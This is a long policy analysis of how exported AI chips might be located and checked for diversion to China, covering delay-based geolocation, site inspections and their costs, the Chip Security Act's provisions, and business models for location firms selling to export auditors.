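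The Megaspeed case also raises doubts about how freely officials can investigate Nvidia's customers. The New York Times reported that a Commerce Department inquiry into the company stopped after Nvidia became involved, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the MIT Technology Review article. Martin cites news reports that Huang had an affair with a technology executive whose former employer is under investigation for smuggling. These reports don't show that Nvidia hid a diversion, but they are good reasons not to let the seller alone decide which anomalies to report to BIS.

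Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the November measures are a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The measures came the day before Huang was due to face Congress. A policy adopted under such pressure could weaken once the pressure eases, unless BIS makes it a condition of export.

An independent firm adds little to the identity check because it has to rely on Nvidia's keys and certificates. It can add much more by measuring the location from its own landmarks, setting the thresholds and reporting failures directly to BIS. Nvidia has sales records that an outside firm lacks, and it can refuse a suspicious customer's next order. It would be most useful for Nvidia to confirm which chip is responding and for someone else to establish its location.

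BIS could have an independent firm test a random sample of data centres instead of measuring every chip a second time. Suppose Fleet Intelligence listed 1,000 data centres and 20 of them had false locations. If the firm tested 100 at random, and its test always exposed a false location, it would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. Operators wouldn't know which sites the firm would choose, so all of them would have a reason to report their locations truthfully. The firm would still need BIS or Nvidia to require operators to let its challenges through their firewalls.

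## Do remote checks find more smuggled chips per dollar than inspections?

CSET researchers concluded in 2026 that inspections never detect more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks do. Costs published by IAPS suggest that the two are closer, and that inspections would be cheaper if there were few enough chips to monitor. Much of the difference between these findings probably comes from the cost of the landmark servers that delay checks need, for which IAPS researchers have given two very different figures.

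### Five ways to look for a chip

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assesses five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, clues from the networks a chip connects to, and delay checks. Feldgoise told Tavenner that an effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In CSET's assessment, only physical inspections and delay checks meet all four criteria. The others all fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

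Avellar and Grunewald rated a similar list in the same year.

| Method | What happens | CSET | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | An inspector counts servers and reads a sample of serial numbers | Meets all four criteria | High effectiveness |
| Video inspection | Fixed cameras film the chips, or staff carry a camera around | Falls short | Medium |
| Random return | The owner sends chosen chips to a US office | Falls short | High |
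| Records | Somebody compares inventories or shipping papers | Falls short | Low (for shipping papers) |
| Delay check | Landmarks time the chip's replies | Meets all four criteria | High |

The clearest disagreement is over random returns. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Meeting the deadline should show that the chips were already in the country. But a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler could bring a chip back in hand luggage and give it to a local courier in time. The expense and risk of doing this for every request would deter some smugglers, but on-time delivery wouldn't prove where the chip had been. Embassy staff would also have to recognise replicas and cheaper chips with the right serial number attached.

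Random returns are better at exposing a smuggling scheme than at finding each missing chip. If an owner of 5,000 chips had sold a tenth of them to China, asking it to return 30 at random would select at least one missing chip 96% of the time. Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden on owners to be small because data centres already swap out faulty chips. This holds if the sample is drawn from all exported chips, but not if one owner has to return all 30. At Delta's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, an owner of 5,000 chips would swap out about 22 a year, so 30 returns would more than double that work.

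Video inspections are also hard to verify. Staff can walk through the building with a camera while an auditor tells them which rack to open or asks them to hold up a code. Fixed cameras can watch the chips continuously, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material. In both cases, an operator might replace the live video with AI-generated footage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest unpredictable instructions, cameras that film one another, and a cryptographic certificate inside each camera. The certificate would prove which camera took the picture but not where the camera was. The IAEA's own tamper-resistant models aren't on sale, and Avellar and Grunewald couldn't confirm that the best commercial alternative they found records its location.

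Records are easy to forge, but an inspector can't do much without them. BIS's licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received, but not how many it still has. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres approved under its Validated End User programme, but its general record-keeping rules don't cover inventories. An inspector at any other data centre may therefore arrive without a reliable list of what should be there.

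### Ten million scenarios

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what site visits and delay checks would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Site visits did not outperform delay checks in any scenario. CSET concludes that the best approach would probably be delay checks with a small number of physical inspections. Feldgoise sees inspections as especially useful for following up on a suspicious result. For now, CSET recommends that BIS let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria.

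Ten million is the number of combinations of assumptions the researchers tried, not the amount of evidence they had. Seven uncertain quantities with ten possible values each would produce that many combinations. Nobody has run delay checks on a large number of exported chips, so some of the values have to be estimates. The result is convincing if the combinations include cases where inspections are cheap and reliable and the landmark network is expensive. IAPS's figures provide a way to test this.

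### Seventy inspections a month

Grunewald, who wants private auditors to do most of the inspecting, estimates that 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. He puts the cost at about $2.5 million a year and treats this as an upper bound, because auditors would have a reason to find cheaper methods.

The monthly chance of detection, p, follows from the six-month figure. If the chance is the same every month, and each month is independent of the others, then:

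(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.39

An inspector would therefore have about a 39% chance each month of discovering a particular diversion, and would take about two and a half months on average to discover it.

Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so each would cost about $3,000. That seems reasonable for an auditor who lives in Kuala Lumpur, spends a day at a nearby data centre and writes a report, but too low for two people who fly in from the United States. At $10,000 a visit, inspections would cost $8.4 million a year per million chips.

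The estimate is even more sensitive to site size. Seventy visits can reach 39% of a million chips only if the average visit covers about 5,600 of them. If all the sites were that size, there would be about 180. If the chips were instead in 2,000 sites with 500 each, seventy visits a month would reach only 3.5% of them, and the chance of detection within six months would fall to 19%. Raising it back to 95% would take almost 790 visits a month and cost $28 million a year.

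Grunewald's estimate assumes that auditors visit larger sites more often. This covers more chips per visit, but it would also give smugglers a reason to use small sites. The sham property company in Florida sent only 400 A100s to China.

Even 840 visits a year would be a big change for BIS, which made 1,509 end-use checks in 2023 for goods of every kind. Two million chips would need 1,680 visits, more than that entire total.

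### Dummy servers

Grunewald's figures also depend on inspectors noticing a diversion when they visit. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the men tried to hide the diversion from an inspection by setting up non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. The replicas had the manufacturer's labels and stickers with the expected serial numbers. One of the men allegedly attended the inspection posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

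Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the people they meet against a list submitted in advance, look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment works. Attestation is a better test than seeing whether a server works, because a smuggler could put a cheap chip in the right case.

Suppose dummies fooled inspectors half the time. If visits were independent, the chance of detection would fall to about 20% a month, or 73% over six months. But dummies that fool one inspector will probably fool the next. If half of all smugglers could deceive every inspector, the chance of detection over six months would be about 48%, and more visits could not raise it above 50%.

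Inspections can also easily miss small thefts. A site with 5,600 chips, eight per server, has 700 servers, and an inspector might examine 20 of them closely. If a tenth of the servers were dummies, the inspector would have an 88% chance of examining at least one. If only seven of the 700 were dummies, the chance would be about 18%.

Even a perfect inspection can't catch chips that are diverted after it. In the DeepSeek case, smugglers allegedly removed the Blackwell chips only after server companies had inspected them. Random repeat visits would have had a 39% chance each month of finding the chips gone, but discovery would have taken two and a half months on average, and DeepSeek could already have been using them by then. A late discovery would still help BIS stop the next sale to the same buyer.

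Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's heavy reliance on routine visits to particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to assess everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. Chip inspectors who visit only the sites on their list would likewise miss a shipment that never reached any of those sites, unless they compared the list with sales records.

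### What does a landmark network cost?

Citing Brass and Aarne's 2024 paper, Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing firmware for delay checks at less than $1 million, and the cost of a network of landmarks at between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Transformer also reports that the firmware update could cost less than $1 million.

Yet Brass and Aarne's paper for IAPS puts the cost of the whole scheme at less than $1 million, including several years of maintenance. This is consistent with their estimates for individual landmark servers, which would each cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. They estimate that several dozen would be enough to rule out restricted countries. Forty would cost $80,000 to $260,000 a year to run, or $300,000 to $900,000 over three years with set-up included.

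The later range starts at more than nine times the annual cost of those 40 landmarks, probably because it describes a larger network. Five hundred landmarks at $5,000 to $25,000 a year each would cost exactly $2.5 million to $12.5 million, and according to AI Frontiers, good worldwide accuracy would require at most 500. If the range does assume 500 landmarks, the higher price is for finding a chip anywhere on earth, and the lower price is for showing that a chip isn't in China, which is mainly what export enforcement needs.

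The lower figure is probably still an underestimate. Brass and Aarne call their calculation "extremely tentative". Their running costs cover only data centre fees and maintenance, and one full-time engineer could cost as much as all 40 landmarks.

### The break-even point

The cost of inspections rises with the number of chips, or at least with the number of sites. A landmark costs about the same whether it checks one data centre or 50, so the landmark network becomes cheaper than inspections once there are enough chips. The break-even number of chips is the network's annual cost divided by the annual inspection cost per chip. At Grunewald's price, inspections cost $2.50 per chip.

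| Annual cost of the network | Break-even at $3,000 a visit | Break-even at $10,000 a visit |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 (40 landmarks, low 2024 price) | 32,000 chips | 9,500 chips |
| $260,000 (40 landmarks, high 2024 price) | 104,000 chips | 31,000 chips |
| $2.5 million (later range, low end) | 1 million chips | 300,000 chips |
| $12.5 million (later range, high end) | 5 million chips | 1.5 million chips |

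At the later prices and $3,000 per visit, inspections would sometimes find more smuggled chips per dollar. For 500,000 chips, inspections would cost $1.25 million a year, compared with at least $2.5 million for the network. Inspectors would detect 95% of diversions within six months, so even a perfect network could find only about 5% more.

CSET found no scenario like this, so at least one of its assumptions must be less favourable to inspections than IAPS's. Its scenarios could have more chips, a cheaper network, inspections that cost more or miss more, or more weight on finding chips quickly. The 2024 network prices alone would explain the result, because at those prices the break-even point is at most 104,000 chips, and Megaspeed by itself imported at least 136,000.

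The break-even calculation ignores the speed advantage of remote checks. Weekly remote checks would reveal within days that a data centre's worth of chips had gone missing. To have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion within one month, inspectors would have to visit almost every site every month. With 180 equal sites, that would take about 170 visits a month and cost $6 million a year.

The network's price excludes follow-up on failed checks, which will sometimes include a visit. If failed checks led to 200 visits a year at $3,000 each, they would add $600,000. That is more than the cost of running 40 landmarks, even at the high 2024 price, but less than the $2.5 million for 840 random visits. The visits would also go to sites that had already failed a check, which is the main argument for CSET's combination of the two methods.

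Inspections can also find chips that landmarks can't, such as those still boxed in a warehouse. An inspector can open the box and plug the chip in to attest it, while a landmark gets no reply until the owner plugs it in. BIS would therefore want to visit some sites with no failed checks, especially where a buyer has received many chips and installed few.

These costs are small compared with the value of the chips. Grunewald puts the cost of inspections at 0.005% of the purchase price, which implies a price of about $50,000 per chip. A $12.5 million network for a million chips would add $12.50 per chip each year. If smugglers diverted 10,000 of those chips in a year and the network detected them all, each detection would cost $1,250, or 2.5% of the chip's price. BIS could use both methods if exporters paid for them, so the choice between them should depend more on how well they work than on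 a few million dollars.

Calculations of smuggled chips found per dollar leave out the smugglers who give up because they expect to be caught. Feldgoise thinks location checks would deter some smugglers by making smuggling more expensive, but he thinks the size of the effect can't be known.

### Who owns the data centre?

A chip can be at the location on its paperwork and still be there illegally, because a Chinese company's subsidiary needs an export licence even outside China, as BIS reaffirmed in May 2026. A landmark near Johor could correctly place a chip in Malaysia, but it could not show whether the data centre's parent company is Chinese.

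BIS's November 2026 rule makes this difference more important. The rule exempts American-owned buyers in Malaysia from the new licence requirement, so two neighbouring data centres there may need different permissions for the same chip. Voltgrid News notes that even at their best, delay checks are too coarse to distinguish nearby data centres reliably. If an American-owned company sold its chips to a Chinese-owned one next door, the chips' reply times would hardly change.

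Kondi lists corporate ownership as a separate way that restricted chips probably reach Chinese users, and examines the ownership structure behind Megaspeed as an example. Investigating such a structure requires company filings rather than landmark servers.

Exporters already have to find out who their customers are. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters also use specialised software to search public records for links between the buyer and restricted companies. They rate the effectiveness of these checks as medium. The checks take place before a sale, so they can't reveal a later change in the buyer's ownership. A delay check can be repeated every week but gives no information about ownership, so neither can replace the other.

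Resale makes ownership harder to follow. Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it intends to divert them. Under BIS's guidance, they must ask questions when a sale has warning signs, and they can't deliberately avoid finding out, for example by telling sales staff not to let customers discuss how they will use the chips. American export law also binds foreign resellers, but American officials may need help from a reseller's government to see its records. Without those records, they may be unable to trace the chips past the first resale.

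### Who is using the chips?

A Chinese company can use chips without owning or importing them by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called this a path of least resistance for restricted companies seeking to get around controls on physical exports. Because the chips never move, they would pass every location check.

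BIS responded with the November rule, which it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the existing restrictions (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies when a data centre provides "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China, and the rule treats Hong Kong as part of China. The requirement therefore covers a start-up registered in Singapore if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen.

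To enforce this, BIS has to know who the data centre's customers are, who owns them and how much computing power each one gets. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the capacity that cloud companies provide to customers. They rate the idea as new, fairly intrusive and of medium effectiveness. An auditor might find, for instance, that a data centre with 5,600 chips had rented 2,000 of them to the start-up in Singapore. The auditor could establish this from contracts and bills, but a dishonest operator could forge those too, or split the order among shell companies.

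Nvidia has said it will apply the new rules on remote access worldwide and supports legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. Like BIS, it would first have to learn who a data centre's customers are.

If location checks made smuggling harder while renting stayed easy, some Chinese companies would presumably rent chips remotely instead. CSET's comparison counts diverted chips detected per dollar, which is a fair way to choose between two methods of finding chips, but it doesn't measure how much computing power China loses. A company that failed to smuggle 2,000 chips out of Malaysia could rent 2,000 in Johor, and the landmarks would correctly show that all the rented chips were still in Malaysia.

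## What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would require AI chips sold abroad to come with a way to check that nobody has diverted them to China or another restricted country. The original bill, from May 2025, called for location verification on every chip. Later versions also allow inspections and written assurances from trusted companies, and leave the choice to the Secretary of Commerce. Demand for GeoComply's and Lucid's tools would therefore depend mostly on a rule that the Commerce Department hasn't written yet.

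### From a Senate bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill on 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group linked to the think tank FDD, lists eight original House sponsors, four from each party, led by Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster.

The Senate text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave Commerce 180 days to require every advanced chip to have mechanisms "that implement location verification". Later drafts were looser. A July 2025 draft (U.S. Congress, 2025) counted site audits and company certifications as acceptable mechanisms. A late August amendment (U.S. Congress, 2025) still required a mechanism that permits location verification but extended the deadline to a year.

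In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version of the bill by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. This version calls for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, which an inspector could provide without remote measurement.

Supporters then tried to add the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), while Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the chip measures the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Scott led the Senate hearing with Jensen Huang the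 same day.

House Republicans released the final defence bill on 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures, and Congress was expected to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The bill wasn't law as of 9 December. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

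The details below come from the version Huizenga offered as an amendment in June 2026, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The December wording may differ. A former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) said negotiators softened one of the accompanying measures, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment.

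### Which chips, and what counts as a check?

The June text covers the export control categories that include the A100, H100 and B200, the servers that contain such chips, and close equivalents. It applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres, so gaming cards are exempt. CPUs and network switches are exempt too.

The requirement would apply when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not cover an H100 already running in Malaysia until the chip changed hands or left the country. The Act would therefore do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that have probably reached China already.

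Each covered product would need a "chip security mechanism", which could be any of the following:

- **Site audits:** periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved location.
- **Company attestations:** periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for. They may come from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another company that Commerce considers reliable.
- **Delay checks:** "ping-based location verification" using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware.
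- **Other methods:** anything else, or any combination, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip hasn't been diverted to a restricted country.

A company attestation is a statement by people, unlike the cryptographic attestation that a chip produces. The text allows it only if the American company or its subsidiaries keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud company could probably meet this condition in its own data centre in Malaysia, but a server maker that sold the same chips to a Malaysian company could not, because it would no longer control them.

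### Who chooses, and by when?

The Secretary of Commerce would decide which verification methods sellers may use, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. A seller could comply by inspection alone only if Commerce allowed it, which the bill's June text does not prohibit. CSET's recommendation to BIS would also leave inspection available.

Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could accept attestations from an American cloud company in Britain, for example, and require delay checks from a little-known reseller in Thailand.

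The table shows the deadlines, assuming that the Act becomes law on 31 December 2026 and that Commerce uses all the time it has.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the mechanisms Commerce plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, and mechanisms required | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of possible improvements | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
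| Improved mechanisms required, if Commerce wants them | 2 years after the assessment | 31 December 2030 |

Commerce must base the first requirement on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. This gives GeoComply, which already has a service on the market, an advantage over Lucid. But GeoComply's method has no published test on AI chips, so an opponent could argue that it wasn't feasible on that date either. Inspections would easily meet the standard, because BIS already carries them out.

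The Act also doesn't direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical hardware changes. Lucid's control modules and network cards would therefore probably stay optional, although Commerce could accept them under the fourth category.

Commerce could also waive any of the requirements if it found that they unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers haven't dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand. These conditions are demanding, but a firm that invested in landmarks would still be relying on a rule that Commerce could suspend.

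### What would BIS learn?

The original bill required exporters with a licence or other authorisation to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Because this duty depended on what exporters knew, those that did not check on their chips would have had little to report.

The March 2026 version of the Act required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted to a restricted country (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Under the June text, the final rule "may" include this duty but doesn't have to. If Commerce left it out, a seller could pay for weekly delay checks and BIS might not hear about any failures.

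The choice of mechanism also determines how often reports would be needed. In every round of delay checks, some chips that had not been diverted would fail to respond because their servers were down. The June text allows reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism, which should keep most of these out of the reports. Permanently broken chips would still be reported unless their owners accounted for them. With an annual audit, a missing chip might not count as a failure until the next visit.

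The June version also covers fewer kinds of diversion. Suppose a company in Johor sells its chips to a Chinese-owned data centre next door. The original reporting duty would have applied if the exporter learned of the sale, because the chips had gone to the wrong user. The June version's wouldn't, because the chips are still in Malaysia.

BIS could also learn about such a sale from a chip registry. The June text lets Commerce verify who owns exported chips and record each chip's location and current user. Commerce could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips to provide information for the registry. The original bill let it demand this only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The wider power could help BIS trace chips beyond the first resale, but Commerce wouldn't have to use it.

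None of this would reveal whether a Chinese company was renting the chips remotely. A separate part of the defence bill would require Commerce to license remote access, according to the former official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld.

### Would sellers need a location firm?

If Commerce accepted site audits, sellers would mainly need inspectors. At Grunewald's price of about $3,000 a visit, an annual audit of a data centre with 5,600 chips would cost about 54 cents per chip. By comparison, Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. This accounts for the total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million that IAPS researchers later gave.

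How often Commerce required audits would therefore matter a lot to GeoComply. A $25,000 landmark costs about as much as eight inspections. If "periodic" meant once a year, a landmark would be cheaper than inspections only if it could serve at least nine data centres. If it meant once a month, a landmark would be cheaper even for a single data centre, where inspections would cost $36,000 a year. These figures exclude GeoComply's fee, which it doesn't publish, and the cost of following up on failed checks.

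Company attestations would probably create the least demand. An American cloud company already tracks the equipment in its own data centres and could sign a statement based on its inventory. It might buy an outside check to support the statement, but the text doesn't specifically require one.

A requirement for delay checks would help location firms most, though they would still have to compete with Nvidia. The June text requires the landmark to be "trusted" but not to be run by someone independent of the seller. Nvidia could seek approval for its free Fleet Intelligence tool, either as a delay check or under the fourth category. GeoComply would be in a much stronger position if Commerce required the checker to be independent.

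It is also unclear who the customers would be. Under the June text, Commerce would have to seek comments on which kinds of companies the requirement should apply to. The text exempts factories that only make chips designed by others. If the requirement applied to chip designers, GeoComply might have only a few large customers, including its main competitor. If it applied to every reseller and data centre, there would be many more customers, including small ones that couldn't build their own system.

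An earlier BIS rule for approved foreign data centres named delay checks as an acceptable way to show where chips were. It is uncertain whether that provision still applies. The Validated End User programme for such data centres is still running, but the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS chose not to enforce, revised the programme in January 2025. Even if the provision still applies, companies selling chips to anyone other than an approved data centre couldn't rely on it.

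### The case for the bill

Supporters argue that export controls are easy to evade if nobody checks where the chips go. FDD Action endorsed the bill in March 2026 because it would make the controls more effective and make advanced chips harder for China to get. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for the government to explore location verification to ensure that chips aren't in "countries of concern", as Transformer reports.

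Even the bill's weakest options would add some oversight. BIS makes so few end-use checks that it probably never inspects most exported chips. An annual audit of every foreign data centre that received new AI chips would greatly increase the number of inspections, even if a careful smuggler could deceive some of the auditors.

The bill could also benefit sellers. Commerce would have to tell Congress whether chips with security mechanisms should face looser controls in some countries. If better checks led to faster approval, sellers would have a commercial reason to buy better checks than the bill requires. However, the June text requires only recommendations, not faster approval.

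GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis supported the bill in a joint letter in June 2026, which acknowledged that they would benefit from it. The letter shows that companies want to supply this market, but it is much weaker evidence that their products work. The three would also benefit unequally. GeoComply sells a service that could meet a requirement for delay checks. Multibeam or Fortaegis might help build an identity into chips during manufacture, but that would need the kind of hardware change that the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require.

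### Too demanding or too weak?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, has opposed the bill since at least July 2025, when it and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Transformer quotes their complaint that "burdensome" tracking requirements could cost too much "without achieving its stated goals". They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation.

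SIA repeated its opposition in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It is fair to call delay checks on a large number of exported chips untested. The claim that tracking may be infeasible is harder to defend, because Nvidia has its own location software and, by Foster's account, privately told him it could build such a system. That objection is even weaker against the whole bill, because a seller might be able to comply by sending an inspector.

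Congress has also met much of the industry's demand for a review. Under the June text, Commerce must consult companies and outside experts, analyse costs and report on feasible mechanisms before it proposes a rule. Critics objected to the original 180-day deadline because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. The deadline is now a year, and the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require such changes for location verification. IAPS estimated that a firmware-based system could take as little as six months.

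SIA's concern about cost is more persuasive. Buyers who dislike being tracked might choose chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, although Transformer judged in 2025 that these were still far behind in quality and scale. The June text addresses this concern by requiring a yearly assessment of foreign competition and allowing the rules to be waived.

Rehman argues the opposite, that the bill is too weak. The bill's text supports the main points of this criticism, though Rehman has no legal training and says it isn't deeply researched. "Periodic" audits don't have to be random or at short notice, so an operator could know the date in advance and set up dummy servers, as the men in the Super Micro case allegedly did. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits, which the word "periodic" doesn't rule out.

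Rehman also objects to the deadlines. Moving the first from 180 days to a year adds about six months. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025 works out at 330,000 smuggled H100-equivalents a year, so about 165,000 more could reach China in that time if smuggling continued at the same rate. The delay would account for fewer than that, because no mechanism would stop every shipment. Rehman points out that the deadlines are only upper limits and wants Commerce to act much sooner. But if Commerce rushed the rule, it might accept annual audits, because inspectors need no new firmware or landmarks.

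## Could location firms sell licences to export auditors?

GeoComply and Lucid Computing can't sell technology licences to export auditors yet, because none exist. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that BIS has no system for accrediting them. If BIS set one up, auditors would have good reasons to buy location tools. But a tool that only replaced inspections would be worth about $2 per chip a year, so the market would be small unless BIS demanded faster or more thorough checks than inspectors can cheaply provide.

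### How export auditing would work

Onni Aarne and Grunewald proposed export auditors in a working paper for IAPS. A company that imports certain goods, such as AI chips, would have to hire a private audit firm that BIS had accredited. The firm would write an audit plan, get BIS to approve it, and carry it out, mainly through random visits to data centres. It would tell BIS if it found evidence of a violation. BIS could penalise a firm that didn't carry out its plan.

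The auditors could be large accountancy firms, manufacturers, start-ups that specialise in export audits, or inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV. They would compete for importers' business, which should keep prices down and give them a reason to find methods cheaper than visits.

BIS could introduce the scheme by making an audit a condition of an export licence, or by letting exporters ship without a licence if an approved auditor monitored the goods. Both options depend on exporters otherwise needing a licence. BIS's November 2026 rule made the idea more practical by extending the licence requirement to five more countries. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, so location firms could submit comments asking for an audit condition.

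IAPS's summary of the proposal leaves auditors free to develop new methods but doesn't mention companies that might supply them. Avellar and Grunewald's more detailed description gives auditors no part in running delay checks. In their plan, chip makers write the firmware and set up the landmarks, and BIS periodically asks exporters or chip owners to start a check. The plans give auditors a role in site visits, video inspections and paperwork reviews. A location firm that wanted to sell to auditors would have to persuade BIS to let auditors run delay checks. There is a good argument for this, since a chip owner under suspicion shouldn't be the one who starts the check.

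A location tool would cover only part of an auditor's job. Grunewald also expects auditors to verify who the end user is, and BIS might ask them to check whether a data centre rents too much computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule set the limit at 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance, which is about 760 H100s.

### Three business models

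A location firm could license its tool to auditors, become an auditor itself, or sell the tool to chip makers and data centres, with auditors reviewing the results. No rule specifies who would hold the records or be responsible for a missed diversion, so the table shows what would probably follow from the IAPS proposal, existing export law and ordinary commercial practice.

| | Licence to auditors | Location firm becomes an auditor | Sale to chip makers or data centres |
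|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the location firm | The auditor, out of the importer's fee | The importer | The chip maker or data centre |
| Who holds the evidence | The location firm, with copies for the auditor | The location firm | The customer, which shares it with the auditor |
| Whom BIS could penalise besides the smuggler | An auditor that didn't follow its plan | The location firm, if it didn't follow its plan | An auditor that didn't follow its plan, or a seller that knew of the diversion |

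Licensing would suit an inspection company that has staff near the data centres but no landmarks of its own. Its inspectors could concentrate on sites with slow or missing replies. The contract would need to give the company the raw reply times and signed messages as well as a pass-or-fail result. Without this data, the company couldn't defend its conclusions to BIS, or recheck old results if somebody later found a fault in the tool.

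A location firm that became an auditor would keep the whole fee, but it would need its own inspectors or a hired inspection company. At Grunewald's rate, a million chips require 840 visits a year. Rival auditors would be less willing to license the firm's tool, because a competitor would learn who their clients were and where those clients kept their chips. The firm would also have to report failures of its own product, which would be less comfortable than reporting failures of somebody else's.

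Selling to chip makers and data centres is closest to what happens now. GeoComply aims its export service at exporters' compliance teams, and Nvidia gives Fleet Intelligence to data centres for free. But the auditor would see only what the customer passed on. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on export compliance audits, advises auditors to find out who supplied each piece of information and what incentives that person had. For a location check, the simplest solution is for the landmarks to send their records straight to the auditor.

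Exporters may also have a legal reason not to buy location checks. An exporter that bought them would see more warning signs than a competitor that didn't, and would be legally required to investigate those signs. A rule that made every exporter use location checks would remove this disadvantage.

None of the three models makes anyone clearly liable for a missed diversion. Under the proposal, BIS could penalise an auditor for not following its plan, but not necessarily for reaching a wrong result. If an approved plan relies on a location tool, and a smuggler defeats the tool by having a CPU in Malaysia respond in place of a GPU in China, an auditor that followed the plan might face no penalty.

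The auditor could try to recover its losses from the location firm, but software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees they have received. A licence at $1.90 per chip would bring in about $10,600 a year for a data centre with 5,600 chips, which would have cost about $280 million. In practice, BIS would bear most of the risk of a bad tool, so it would need to test the tool before approving a plan that relied on it.

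### How much could a location firm charge?

An auditor that can meet BIS's requirements with inspections alone won't pay more for a tool than the tool saves. Grunewald's estimate for inspections works out at $2.50 per chip a year, and some visits would still be necessary. The highest fee an auditor would accept is:

L ≤ I − F + V × E

L is the annual licence fee, I is the cost of inspections without the tool, and F is the cost of the inspections still needed with it, all per chip. E is the number of extra diversions the tool finds per chip monitored, and V is what the buyer would pay to find each one.

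If the tool finds nothing extra, E is zero. Suppose an auditor monitors a million chips and still makes 200 visits a year, at $3,000 each, to follow up on failed checks. Those visits cost 60 cents per chip, so the tool is worth at most $1.90 per chip. The other rows of the table also assume 200 remaining visits.

| Inspections the tool replaces | Annual cost per million chips | Cost of 200 remaining visits | Highest fee per chip |
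|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald's estimate, $3,000 a visit | $2.5 million | $0.6 million | $1.90 |
| Same number of visits, $10,000 each | $8.4 million | $2 million | $6.40 |
| 95% detection within one month, not six | $6 million | $0.6 million | $5.40 |
| Sites with only 500 chips each | $28 million | $0.6 million | about $27 |

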